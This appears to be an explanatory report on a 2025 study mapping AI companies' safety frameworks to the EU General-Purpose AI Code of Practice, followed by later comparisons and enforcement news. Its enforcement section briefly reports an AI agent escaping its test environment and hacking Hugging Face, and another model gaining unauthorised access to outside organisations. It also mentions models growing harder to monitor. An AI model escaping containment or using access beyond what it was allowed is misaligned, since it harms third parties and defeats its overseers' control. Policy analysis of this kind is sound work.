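# The 2025 Stelling report comparing AI companies' safety practices with the EU Code of Practice

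## The EU Code of Practice and the company documents measured against it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide for companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. It sets out how they can meet their duties under the European Union's AI Act. Independent experts wrote it over several drafts, and the European Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. In April 2025, when the third draft was the latest, Lily Stelling and seven co-authors published a report comparing AI companies' public safety documents with the draft's safety and security measures.

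### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Every provider of a general-purpose model (roughly, the company that places it on the EU market) has to document the model and keep a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. The Act presumes such risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, that class already included GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Article 55(1) of the Act gives their providers four duties:

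- test the model to find systemic risks and reduce them;
- weigh up any systemic risks that the model may pose, and limit them;
- keep a record of serious incidents and report them;
- keep the model secure, both physically and against cyberattack.

The article leaves open how thorough an evaluation has to be and how much risk is too much. The Code fills this gap with commitments, which are general promises, and measures, which are the specific steps that carry them out. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8 of the final text, which covers who within a company answers for systemic risk. Under Measure 8.1, the provider allocates four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Under Measure 8.2, it gives the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and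 computing power. Measure 8.3 concerns a "healthy risk culture". These measures still leave room for argument. The Commission's report concentrates on Measure 8.1 because it most needs clarifying, and adds a detailed checklist for it.

Signing the Code is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance some other way. It is less clear how much legal protection signing gives. CSET describes a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code also complies with the Act. The Commission is more cautious, offering signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The preamble to the third draft would have had signatories recognise that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

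### The third draft

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) is dated 11 March 2025. The roughly 1,000 stakeholders taking part in the drafting had until 30 March to send written feedback. The Act set a deadline of 2 May for the final Code, which the drafters missed by more than two months.

The chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups wrote the text. They were selected by the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025) proposed two commitments for all providers, on transparency and copyright, and 16 more on safety and security only for providers of models with systemic risk. They expected this second group to include only a few companies. The 16 commitments are grouped by subject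 below.

| Subject | Commitments in the third draft |
|---|---|
| The company's overall policy | II.1 Safety and Security Framework; II.9 adequacy assessments |
| Assessing risk | II.2 assessment and mitigation along the model's lifecycle; II.3 risk identification; II.4 risk analysis; II.5 risk acceptance; II.11 independent external assessors |
| Reducing risk | II.6 safety mitigations; II.7 security mitigations |
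| People and responsibility | II.10 responsibility allocation; II.13 non-retaliation against workers who report risks |
| Reports and records | II.8 Model Reports; II.12 serious incident reporting; II.14 notifications; II.15 documentation; II.16 public transparency |

Four of these form the core of the process. Suppose a company fears that its next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under II.1 it must have a written framework that explains how it assesses and limits such risks, and who is responsible for doing so. Under II.3 it selects biological weapons as a risk serious enough to examine for this model, and describes the risk in more detail. Under II.4 it estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be, using tests of the model and information from elsewhere, and taking into account how well its safeguards work. Under II.5 it compares the result with acceptance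 criteria to decide whether to go ahead with development or release.

Measure II.1.2 requires the company to write those criteria down beforehand. If it could set them after seeing the test results, any model could pass. CSET makes this point about the final Code, which keeps the same sequence. Providers still choose what level of risk is acceptable, as CSET also notes, so a company may be held to a lax standard.

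Other commitments are more concrete. Under II.7, a company must protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against well-resourced non-state attackers, including insiders. The draft sets the minimum at SL3, a security level defined by the research organisation RAND. Under II.11, the company must obtain an independent outside assessment before release, unless the model counts as sufficiently safe.

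### Safety frameworks and model cards

Companies developed the documents in the comparison separately from the Code, and had already published safety frameworks by the time its third draft appeared. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published one by the middle of May 2024. Later that month, at the AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, pledging to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

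A model card, which some companies call a system card, accompanies the release of a model and describes the model's abilities, testing and safeguards. It reports what the company did for that model, while the safety framework sets out what the company intends to do.

The framework in II.1 of the Code resembles a company's safety framework, and the Model Report in II.8 resembles a model card, except that the company must also justify its decision to release the model. The main difference is that companies write their frameworks and model cards for the public, whereas the Code's documents go to the AI Office. Under the final text, the Office receives the complete, unredacted framework within five business days of its confirmation. The public may get a summary, but only if publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. CSET criticised this limit because it greatly reduces outside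 scrutiny. Researchers outside the AI Office therefore depend largely on what companies choose to publish.

### The dispute of spring 2025

Companies objected that parts of the draft went further than the Act and that parts were unworkable or needlessly detailed. A five-page paper states both objections most fully. It does not name its author, but an entry in the German parliament's public lobbying register, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2025), lists Microsoft Deutschland GmbH as the filer and shows that the company sent the paper to Germany's economics ministry on 8 April 2025.

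Microsoft's *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) objected mainly to the draft's requirements for external assessment. The draft had a general requirement in II.11, and Measure II.4.11 covered assessors' access to models and resources and the qualifications of evaluators. Microsoft argued that Recital 114 of the Act lets providers choose between internal and external testing, so requiring external assessment had no basis in the law. It added that few people are expert in assessing these risks from outside and that there are no settled standards for judging their work. Microsoft wanted the Code to encourage external assessment rather than require it, and only when a model posed additional risks and the provider lacked the expertise itself but could find qualified assessors.

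Microsoft also opposed setting qualifications such as a PhD for evaluation teams and reporting "near-misses" alongside confirmed incidents. It wanted harmful manipulation removed from the list of systemic risks, arguing that manipulation depends mostly on how a product uses a model. It objected to Measure II.9.2, under which a provider would submit forecasts of a model's capabilities and risks four weeks after first notifying the AI Office of it, because in most cases, Microsoft said, training would not have finished by then.

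Google had made a similar case earlier. In its two-page paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* (2025), it warned of "overly prescriptive" rules and argued that mandatory third-party risk assessments could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks. According to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), the filer, Google Germany GmbH, sent the paper to the finance ministry on 17 February 2025. The paper therefore concerns the second draft. The third draft dropped the key performance indicators Google had objected to but kept outside assessment.

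Trade associations mostly objected to the paperwork. Twelve digital-industry groups called the third draft encouraging but insufficient, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The German industry federation BDI objected to costly reporting in *Risks to Europe’s Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

The drafters, Oliver and colleagues, set out their principles at the front of the document. They wrote that they had drawn on industry best practice, research on AI governance and the experience of providers. They wanted measures to be proportionate to the risk, by which they meant suitable for their purpose, necessary to achieve it, and not excessively burdensome. They also wanted the Code to recognise less burdensome methods that a provider could show were at least as safe.

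Some critics thought the draft required too little. Seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, written for the Centre for European Policy, warned that the Code might merely legitimise what companies were already doing.

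Critics therefore accused the same draft both of going beyond industry practice and of merely approving it. They disagreed partly because a "best practice" can be a measure that one careful company already takes but that is new to the rest. The drafters could therefore draw on industry practice, while CSET could still judge that the final chapter went "far beyond" it. The two industry objections also call for different evidence. A survey of companies can't settle the legal question of whether the Act permits a requirement for outside assessors. The report by Stelling and her co-authors is relevant to the other objection, that some measures are unworkable. This is partly a question of fact, and a step is harder to call unworkable when a competitor already takes it.

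### The final Code and its signatories

The final Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments, down from 16 in the third draft. Much of the reduction came from merging commitments. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), Commitment 1 now covers the framework, its use throughout a model's life and regular checks of its adequacy, which the third draft had spread over Commitments II.1, II.2 and II.9. Protection for workers who report risks moved under the heading of risk culture.

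Industry won some of what it had asked for. Bitkom, the German digital-industry association, welcomed the safety rules' new focus on results instead of prescribed methods. But the drafters rejected several of Microsoft's requests, at least in part. Harmful manipulation remained one of the four risks that every provider in scope must assess, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, and cyber offence. Independent evaluators still get free access to the most advanced versions of a model for monitoring after release, unless an equally safe model is already available to them. A company may still have to review its framework after a near miss.

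The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta declined to sign.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

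The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* said they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* on 2 December that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. In his reading, the Office expects every provider either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way. If he is right, the Office is also using the Code to assess companies that refused to sign it.

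The August requests came a few weeks after a series of security incidents at leading AI companies. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases Brussels could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By 9 October the Commission had demanded information about the incidents from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The AI Office made the demand after finding the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents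 at all (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

In November the Commission sent both companies further questions. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment and its safety and security practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter also describes an open letter from civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, who want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the means to check what providers tell it, since the most demanding obligations rest on the companies' own declarations.

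## What the report compared, how, and how it was received

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) covered all 16 safety and security commitments in the Code's third draft. Three of the eight authors, Lily Stelling, Mick Yang and Leon Staufer, were fellows of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers through mentorship. The others were Rokas Gipiškis, Ze Shen Chin, Siméon Campos, Ariel Gil and Michael Chen. The report's title originally began "Existing Industry Practice for", which suggests that companies were already doing what the draft required, and was later changed to the less assertive "Mapping Industry Practices to".

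### The comparison and its aims

For each measure under Commitments II.1 to II.16, Stelling, Yang and colleagues collected relevant passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. These documents included safety frameworks and model cards.

Stelling and colleagues (2025) wanted to inform talks between regulators and providers by showing which measures already had a precedent in the industry. They did not judge whether any company complied with the law, or say what the Code or the companies should do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the research organisation SaferAI, also treats a precedent as evidence that a measure is feasible, but gives two reasons for caution. A practice that works at one company may not work at another,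 and companies behind the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

*Mapping Industry Practices* found relevant quotations from at least five companies for most of the measures. This suggests that the draft was not largely foreign to the industry. But five companies out of more than a dozen may be a minority, and they may not be the same five for each measure, so it is possible that no single company came close to following the whole draft. The finding also doesn't show how much precedent there was for the remaining measures, which could include some that companies opposed most strongly. This account is based on the report's abstract, not its tables, so it can't list those measures.

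### A worked example

The example below is an illustration and does not come from the report. It uses Commitment II.4, which covers how severe and how likely a risk is, and how well safeguards work. The company passages come from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compiles extracts from twelve companies' frameworks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, published it in March 2025, the same month as the third draft.

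| Passage in the company's framework | Severity | Probability | How well safeguards work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, p. 4: assess safeguards, considering the "likelihood and consequences of misuse" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft, p. 5: rate a dangerous capability as a low, medium, high or critical risk | Yes | No | No |
| xAI, p. 7: prevent its model Grok from "being stolen by a motivated non-state actor" | No | No | No |

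Google DeepMind's passage matches all three parts of the commitment. When a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels, staff develop safeguards, assess how robust they are, and set out the result in a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is low enough. A governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. The passage is narrower than II.4, however, because it concerns misuse and the process starts only when a model has reached a critical level, whereas II.4 applies to every systemic risk the company has identified.

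Microsoft's passage is a partial match. The company rates a model by how much it would help someone do harm. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the rating is medium if the model gives an expert some help with a known threat. It is critical if the model gives an expert meaningful help with a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known threat much easier for a low-skilled person to carry out. This is roughly a scale of severity, with no estimate of how likely anyone is to try or to succeed. Arguably, the scale includes probability indirectly, because an attack becomes more likely when more people can carry it out. Researchers could therefore reasonably disagree about that cell of the table.

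They could also disagree about how much to quote. On page 7 of the same framework, Microsoft promises safeguards that keep a model's risk level at medium. Adding that sentence would change the "No" in Microsoft's last column to a "Yes", or at least a "partly".

The xAI passage is about theft, so it does not match II.4. It partly matches II.7, the commitment to protect unreleased model weights, but it leaves out insiders and the security level SL3, and it states an intention in a document that was still a draft. The mismatch with II.4 does not show that xAI had nothing relevant to that commitment. On the first page of the same draft, xAI acknowledges that advanced models could increase the "expected risk" (a term that combines probability and severity) from weapons of mass destruction, but it is describing AI in general and does not promise there to analyse Grok.

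The example uses a whole commitment, but the report compared companies' practices with each individual measure, which is a stricter test. For instance, Google DeepMind's passage fits the general wording of Commitment II.4 but does not address Measure II.4.11, which covers assessors' access and evaluators' qualifications.

### What a match shows

A match shows that a company has publicly said it does, or will do, something similar. This is useful evidence about whether a measure is unheard of, but much weaker evidence of what happens inside the company. Stelling, Murray and colleagues point out that xAI committed to sharing its evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card.

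A company may also keep its promise and still do the job badly. It can set a capability threshold so high that a dangerous model falls below it, or hire an outside auditor who lacks expertise or independence. In both cases its framework would still contain a suitable passage. Checking whether the process works would require internal documents and test data.

Placing passages side by side can also obscure how strong each commitment is. METR counted Google DeepMind among eight companies whose policies included conditions for halting deployment. In the passage METR quotes, Google DeepMind wrote that a response plan "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold, but Anthropic wrote that it "will pause training" if a model in training reaches capabilities that require stronger security than the company has in place. Both passages are relevant to a measure about stopping, but only Anthropic's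 commits the company to stop under a stated condition.

The SaferAI study used only frameworks, because a model card may record something a company did only once. SaferAI's earlier ratings had covered all public documents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues give the example of open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for unknown dangers instead of checking a fixed list. Anthropic described such work in 2022, but if its current framework doesn't mention it, an outsider can't tell whether the company still does it. The researchers also worried that a wider search would favour companies that publish a lot. The 2025 report included model cards, so it could find evidence of actual testing that frameworks alone would miss, but it also mixed one-off events with ongoing commitments.

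None of this shows whether a company would comply with the law. Some of the draft's duties are owed to a particular authority, and a company may have a similar practice that involves a different one. For example, Anthropic promises in its framework to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" when a model needs stronger protections than its ASL-2 standard. That is a precedent for warning a government about a powerful model, but it would not help fulfil Commitment II.14, under which a company notifies the AI Office.

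### What silence shows

If a search finds no passage, the company may lack the practice or may not have described it in the documents searched. METR notes that some companies may cover internal governance or compliance in separate policies. For example, Microsoft's framework refers to the company's "existing concern reporting channels", which protect employees from retaliation. If Microsoft had left out that sentence, the channels would still have existed, but the framework would have contained nothing on retaliation to compare with Commitment II.13.

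Some companies had not yet reached the point where their own rules applied. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, promised a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations only once its models scored above 50% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. Others had reasons to keep details private. Microsoft said it would publish information about a model's capabilities and risk classification while protecting commercially sensitive information and avoiding disclosures that could create security risks. Companies also had little reason to write public policies on sending reports to the AI Office before the Act's duties applied.

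Stelling, Murray and colleagues read all twelve frameworks and found that no company published severity or probability scores for its risk models, the step-by-step accounts of how a danger could turn into harm. The omission is more telling because the frameworks cover the subject at length and all leave out the same central part. Companies may still calculate such scores privately. But the finding limits what Google DeepMind's full match in the example above shows, since the company promised to consider likelihood but published no estimate of it.

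### How the comparison aged

The report compared two sets of documents that were both about to change. In the final Code, the decision about whether a risk is acceptable moved from Commitment II.5 to Commitment 4, and the allocation of responsibility moved from II.10 to Commitment 8. Wording can change too, so a company practice that matched the draft may not match the final text. Under II.5, a company would use its risk assessment "to inform the decision" on whether to proceed. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of the Future of Life Institute's assessment of AI companies, summarises Measure 4.2 of the final Code more strictly: signatories will base the decision on whether they deem the risks acceptable.

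Under Meta's framework from early 2025, for example, a leadership team "informed by this analysis" will ask for more testing, require further safeguards or approve the release. This fits the draft almost word for word. It fits the final measure less well, because leaders can be informed by an analysis and still give more weight to something else.

The companies' documents changed just as fast. The versions the Future of Life Institute lists for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all date from between 15 April and 22 September 2025. Google DeepMind revised its description of the process used in the example. It had said that a safety case "will be updated" through adversarial testing and revised threat models. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues, the September version says that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" by monitoring after release. A quotation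 that was accurate in April 2025 can therefore mislead readers about what the Code now requires and what the company now promises.

### Reception

The report seems to have attracted little public attention. The Oxford AI Governance Initiative listed it on 11 July 2025, the day after the Commission published the final Code, with an abstract that still described the third draft. MATS also listed it, and showed one citation in March 2026. There is no known press coverage, published critique or company reply, and no known evidence that the report influenced the final text. Drafters or companies may have read it without citing it.

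Even the SaferAI study does not cite the 2025 report among its 57 references, although Stelling and Campos worked on both. It cites METR, the UK AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for earlier work describing what frameworks contain. Stelling, Murray and colleagues do note in a footnote that their criteria resemble some of the Code's provisions, and suggest that future work could map the two against each other to help assess compliance.

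## What later comparisons found, company by company

After the 2025 report, three organisations published their own comparisons, each using a different method. METR placed passages from companies' frameworks beside the wording of the final Code. The Future of Life Institute summarised each framework measure by measure. SaferAI scored the frameworks against its own criteria.

These comparisons share some people and materials, however. SaferAI's study shares two authors, Stelling and Campos, with the 2025 report. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses SaferAI's indicators to organise its chapter on frameworks and draws on evidence SaferAI supplied. Agreement between SaferAI's study and the Index is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between either of them and METR.

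### What the frameworks contain

METR published its latest known edition on 9 December 2025. It looked for nine elements in the frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve described safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and an intention to update the policy. METR counted the other elements as follows:

- security for model weights: 11 companies, all but Naver;
- capability thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities call for stronger protection: 9;
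- a schedule or trigger for evaluations: 9;
- conditions for halting deployment: 9, one more than in March 2025;
- conditions for halting development: 8;
- full capability elicitation: 7.

Elicitation means testing a model with fine-tuning, tools and careful prompting, so that the results don't understate what it can do. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may still be able to carry them out, and a user may later find a prompt that gets around the refusal.

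The eight promises to halt development differ widely in strength. Microsoft will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, which comes close to what Measure 4.2 of the final Code requires. Meta would stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and the company could not mitigate the risk. NVIDIA refers to mechanisms for pausing development "when necessary", which leaves open when that would be.

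METR warns that a gap between a company's framework and the Code does not necessarily mean noncompliance. METR's staff may have missed a passage, the company may fall outside the rules, or a requirement may not yet apply. The company may also keep separate compliance documents, as Anthropic does. Anthropic left the risk of highly persuasive AI out of version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy because it thought the capability was not yet well enough understood. In December 2025 it published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covered harmful manipulation by March 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Someone who read only the better-known policy would miss that coverage.

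### Audits under Measure 8.1

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies with the final Code and found public frameworks for five of them. The table shows the institute's findings on audits beside the scores that Stelling, Murray and colleagues gave in SaferAI's 2026 study, which assessed the same or very similar versions of the five frameworks.

| Company | Future of Life Institute: what the company describes | SaferAI: internal audit | SaferAI: external audit |
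|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Audits of its security programme under its ASL-3 standard | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | Independent security audits for models with "High" capabilities | 0% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | Auditing only as an example of a safeguard | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | Nothing on audits | 0% | 10% |
| xAI | Nothing on audits | 10% | 10% |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | No public framework found | Not scored | Not scored |

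Security audits cover only part of what Measure 8.1 concerns. They help establish whether someone could steal a model, but the measure calls for assurance to the board, or a similar body, that the company's whole process for assessing and reducing systemic risk is adequate. A company could pass a security audit and still have poor tests of whether its models could help someone make biological weapons.

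Anthropic goes somewhat further. In version 2.2 of its policy, it promised that an outside party would review about once a year whether the company had followed the policy's main procedures. The Future of Life Institute records this review under transparency, so it doesn't appear in the Institute's row on audits. Stelling, Murray and colleagues counted it as external audit, but noted that it doesn't cover whether Anthropic's risk controls work.

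How much auditing the Code requires is also debatable. According to the Institute's summary, signatories will designate someone, such as a head of internal audit, to provide assurance. The text quoted by METR requires companies to assign responsibility for assurance, but it lists internal and external auditors only "if available". On that wording, a company would not breach the measure just by lacking an audit department, but it would still have to decide who provides assurance.

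Two companies outside the Institute's sample made the strongest commitments on auditing. Microsoft subjects its framework to independent internal audit, for which SaferAI gave it 50%, the highest score on that criterion. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, promises annual external audits of its compliance, for which it scored 90%.

### Looking for unfamiliar risks

Meta does better on identifying risks. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta's July 2025 framework describes workshops where experts look for new catastrophic outcomes, followed by new tests for any they find. Anthropic's policy described no such process for finding new kinds of risk before release. The Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI some credit for adversarial testing and bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws.

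SaferAI judged this more strictly, giving all twelve companies 10% or less for open-ended testing to discover unknown risks because none stated a clear intention to look for new categories of risk. Testers can find many ways to misuse a model for hacking without checking whether it poses a danger nobody has listed. SaferAI gave Meta 50% for its workshops, but under a separate criterion for monitoring after release. OpenAI's commitment was stronger in an early version of its framework, which included a dedicated workstream for adding new categories of risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues did not find this workstream in the current version.

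### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI's study has 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The researchers took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, not from the Code. A low score therefore shows how far a framework is from established practice in those industries, but it is weak evidence of whether the company meets EU law.

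The scale runs from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored three of the areas and another scored governance. Two others then checked the results for consistency. The right-hand column below gives the total number of elements that METR found for each company.

| Company | SaferAI overall score (2026 study) | METR elements present, out of 9 (December 2025) |
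|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 9 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 9 |
| G42 | 24% | 9 |
| Meta | 21% | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 9 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 9 |
| Amazon | 18% | 8 |
| xAI | 16% | 6 |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 5 |
| Magic | 11% | 7 |
| Naver | 10% | 5 |
| Cohere | 8% | 4 |

The two methods roughly agree on which companies belong near the bottom but give different results for the top. Six companies have every element on METR's list, yet their SaferAI scores range from 18% to 34%. These companies differ mostly in how specific and firm their commitments are, which METR did not try to measure.

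The median score was 18%. Stelling, Murray and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice found among its peers on every criterion. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the combined best practices would score 75%. In risk analysis, the combined best practices would score only 39%. The researchers suggest that companies could borrow governance practices such as risk committees from banking or nuclear power, but that good methods for deciding how much AI risk is acceptable may not exist yet.

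The 54% is a useful target, but no company has shown that it can carry out all of those practices together. Some of the evidence for the 54% also comes from G42's framework, which came third and which the study discloses SaferAI helped to write. G42 scored 90% for having a risk committee at management level, while the next best company, Meta, scored 25%. Without G42, the combined score would be lower. SaferAI's involvement doesn't show that the researchers favoured G42, since a company that takes SaferAI's advice would naturally do well on SaferAI's criteria, but it makes G42's result weaker evidence of what companies do unprompted.

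### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman that he last updated in September 2025, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to what each comparison covers. They scored only explicit commitments in frameworks. Meta gave more detail on how a danger could lead to harm and on monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind left itself more discretion. AI Lab Watch assesses a company's wider safety work, and such broader assessments can include research and model cards. A company with a strong research programme and a vague framework will score better in them than in SaferAI's ratings.

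A one-point lead is also very small. The SaferAI researchers accept that reasonable people could score some passages differently, and a few different scores could reverse the order. The Future of Life Institute asked a panel of experts to grade the frameworks separately from other safety work. In July 2026, after both companies had published new versions, the panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Reviewers praised Google DeepMind's use of RAND's security levels and criticised Meta's treatment of chemical and biological risks. Differences in scope therefore can't explain the whole disagreement.

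### Risk estimates and outside evaluators

The comparisons agree more closely on two weaknesses. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI had already identified both in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), two days after the Commission published the final Code. He had given feedback on the Code during drafting and later co-wrote the SaferAI study, so his article is not an independent check on that study.

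One weakness is risk estimation. The final Code requires companies to state how likely and severe a harm would be, in numbers or in words. Papadatos wrote that companies usually only compare a model's test results with a capability threshold. The passages METR collected mostly fit this description. For instance, one of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. This threshold, like Microsoft's risk levels, doesn't include how likely anyone is to try or succeed.

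Some companies do put numbers on severity:

- Anthropic's compliance framework refers to more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage;
- xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage;
- OpenAI refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

These figures define the harms that concern each company, but not how much risk it would accept, which also depends on probability. A company could use the same definition whether it accepted a 1% yearly chance of such an event or a one-in-a-million chance. Stelling, Murray and colleagues found no company that set its risk tolerance by combining severity with probability.

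Cohere came last overall, but its framework offers perhaps the closest precedent for this measure, and a regulator who read only the highest-scoring frameworks would miss it. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harms on a scale from low to very high, and the Code allows estimates in words. But METR notes that Cohere concentrates on risks to its business customers, including malware and discriminatory outputs, so its method would need adapting to the catastrophic risks the Code covers.

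The other weakness is outside evaluation. The Code generally requires models to be tested by qualified independent evaluators as well as the company's own staff. OpenAI promised to work with outside evaluators if it judged that a release warranted deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". SaferAI scored all twelve companies 0% on committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

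The Future of Life Institute reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 from broader evidence, including a survey of companies. It found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay their outside testers. OpenAI also disclosed that external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, so any risks from that use arose before the outside results were complete.

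METR, an outside group, did review part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In March it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR therefore has a working relationship with one of the companies whose policies it compares.

### Which findings are already out of date

Several companies have changed their promises about pausing. In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not pause. It explained its reasons at length. By 29 April the policy had reached version 3.2. The promise to "pause training" that METR quoted in 2025 and the 34% figure from SaferAI therefore both refer to an older version.

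The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. All four are among the eight companies that METR counted as having conditions for halting development. OpenAI's change was already in its April 2025 framework, so METR had taken that version into account, but METR's figures on halting describe December 2025 and need checking before being treated as current. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the trend as the erosion of a voluntary system before governments had built a durable replacement.

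In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted copies of its publications. It also dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds, a month after releasing Grok 4. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues, Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds.

Google DeepMind made the thresholds in its framework less precise in September 2025. The previous version cited a doubling of the pace of AI research, compared with 2020–2024, as an example of a dangerous acceleration. The new version refers to "historical rates" and gives no figure. It also no longer names the three internal councils that oversaw the framework. The Future of Life Institute still listed those councils in November, noting that the information came from version 2.0. A reader who missed the note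 would think the current framework is clearer about who makes decisions than it is.

The final Code could make such changes easier to follow. Under Measure 1.3, signatories must keep a changelog that explains how and why they revised their framework, but the public may still see only a summary.

Some gaps have narrowed. In July 2025, Papadatos observed in AI Frontiers that no company fully covered the Code's four default risks. Anthropic did not address manipulation, and Meta left out loss of control. Anthropic now lists all four in its compliance framework. Meta added loss of control in a new framework dated 7 April 2026, but manipulation is still missing from the Future of Life Institute's list of Meta's categories. Google DeepMind updated its framework on 17 April. The latest versions the Institute listed for OpenAI and xAI were from April 2025 and August 2025, respectively.

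SaferAI also updated its online ratings by July 2026, according to the Institute, so the scores in the table above apply to the 2025 frameworks. The Institute's own July grades for frameworks ranged from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral, with a C+ for OpenAI and a D for xAI. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published frameworks but each received a D-, partly because reviewers gave them credit for their safety teams.

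Mistral's F should be interpreted cautiously because, although the Institute found no public framework, the company signed the Code and may have given one to the AI Office. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, has published a detailed framework.
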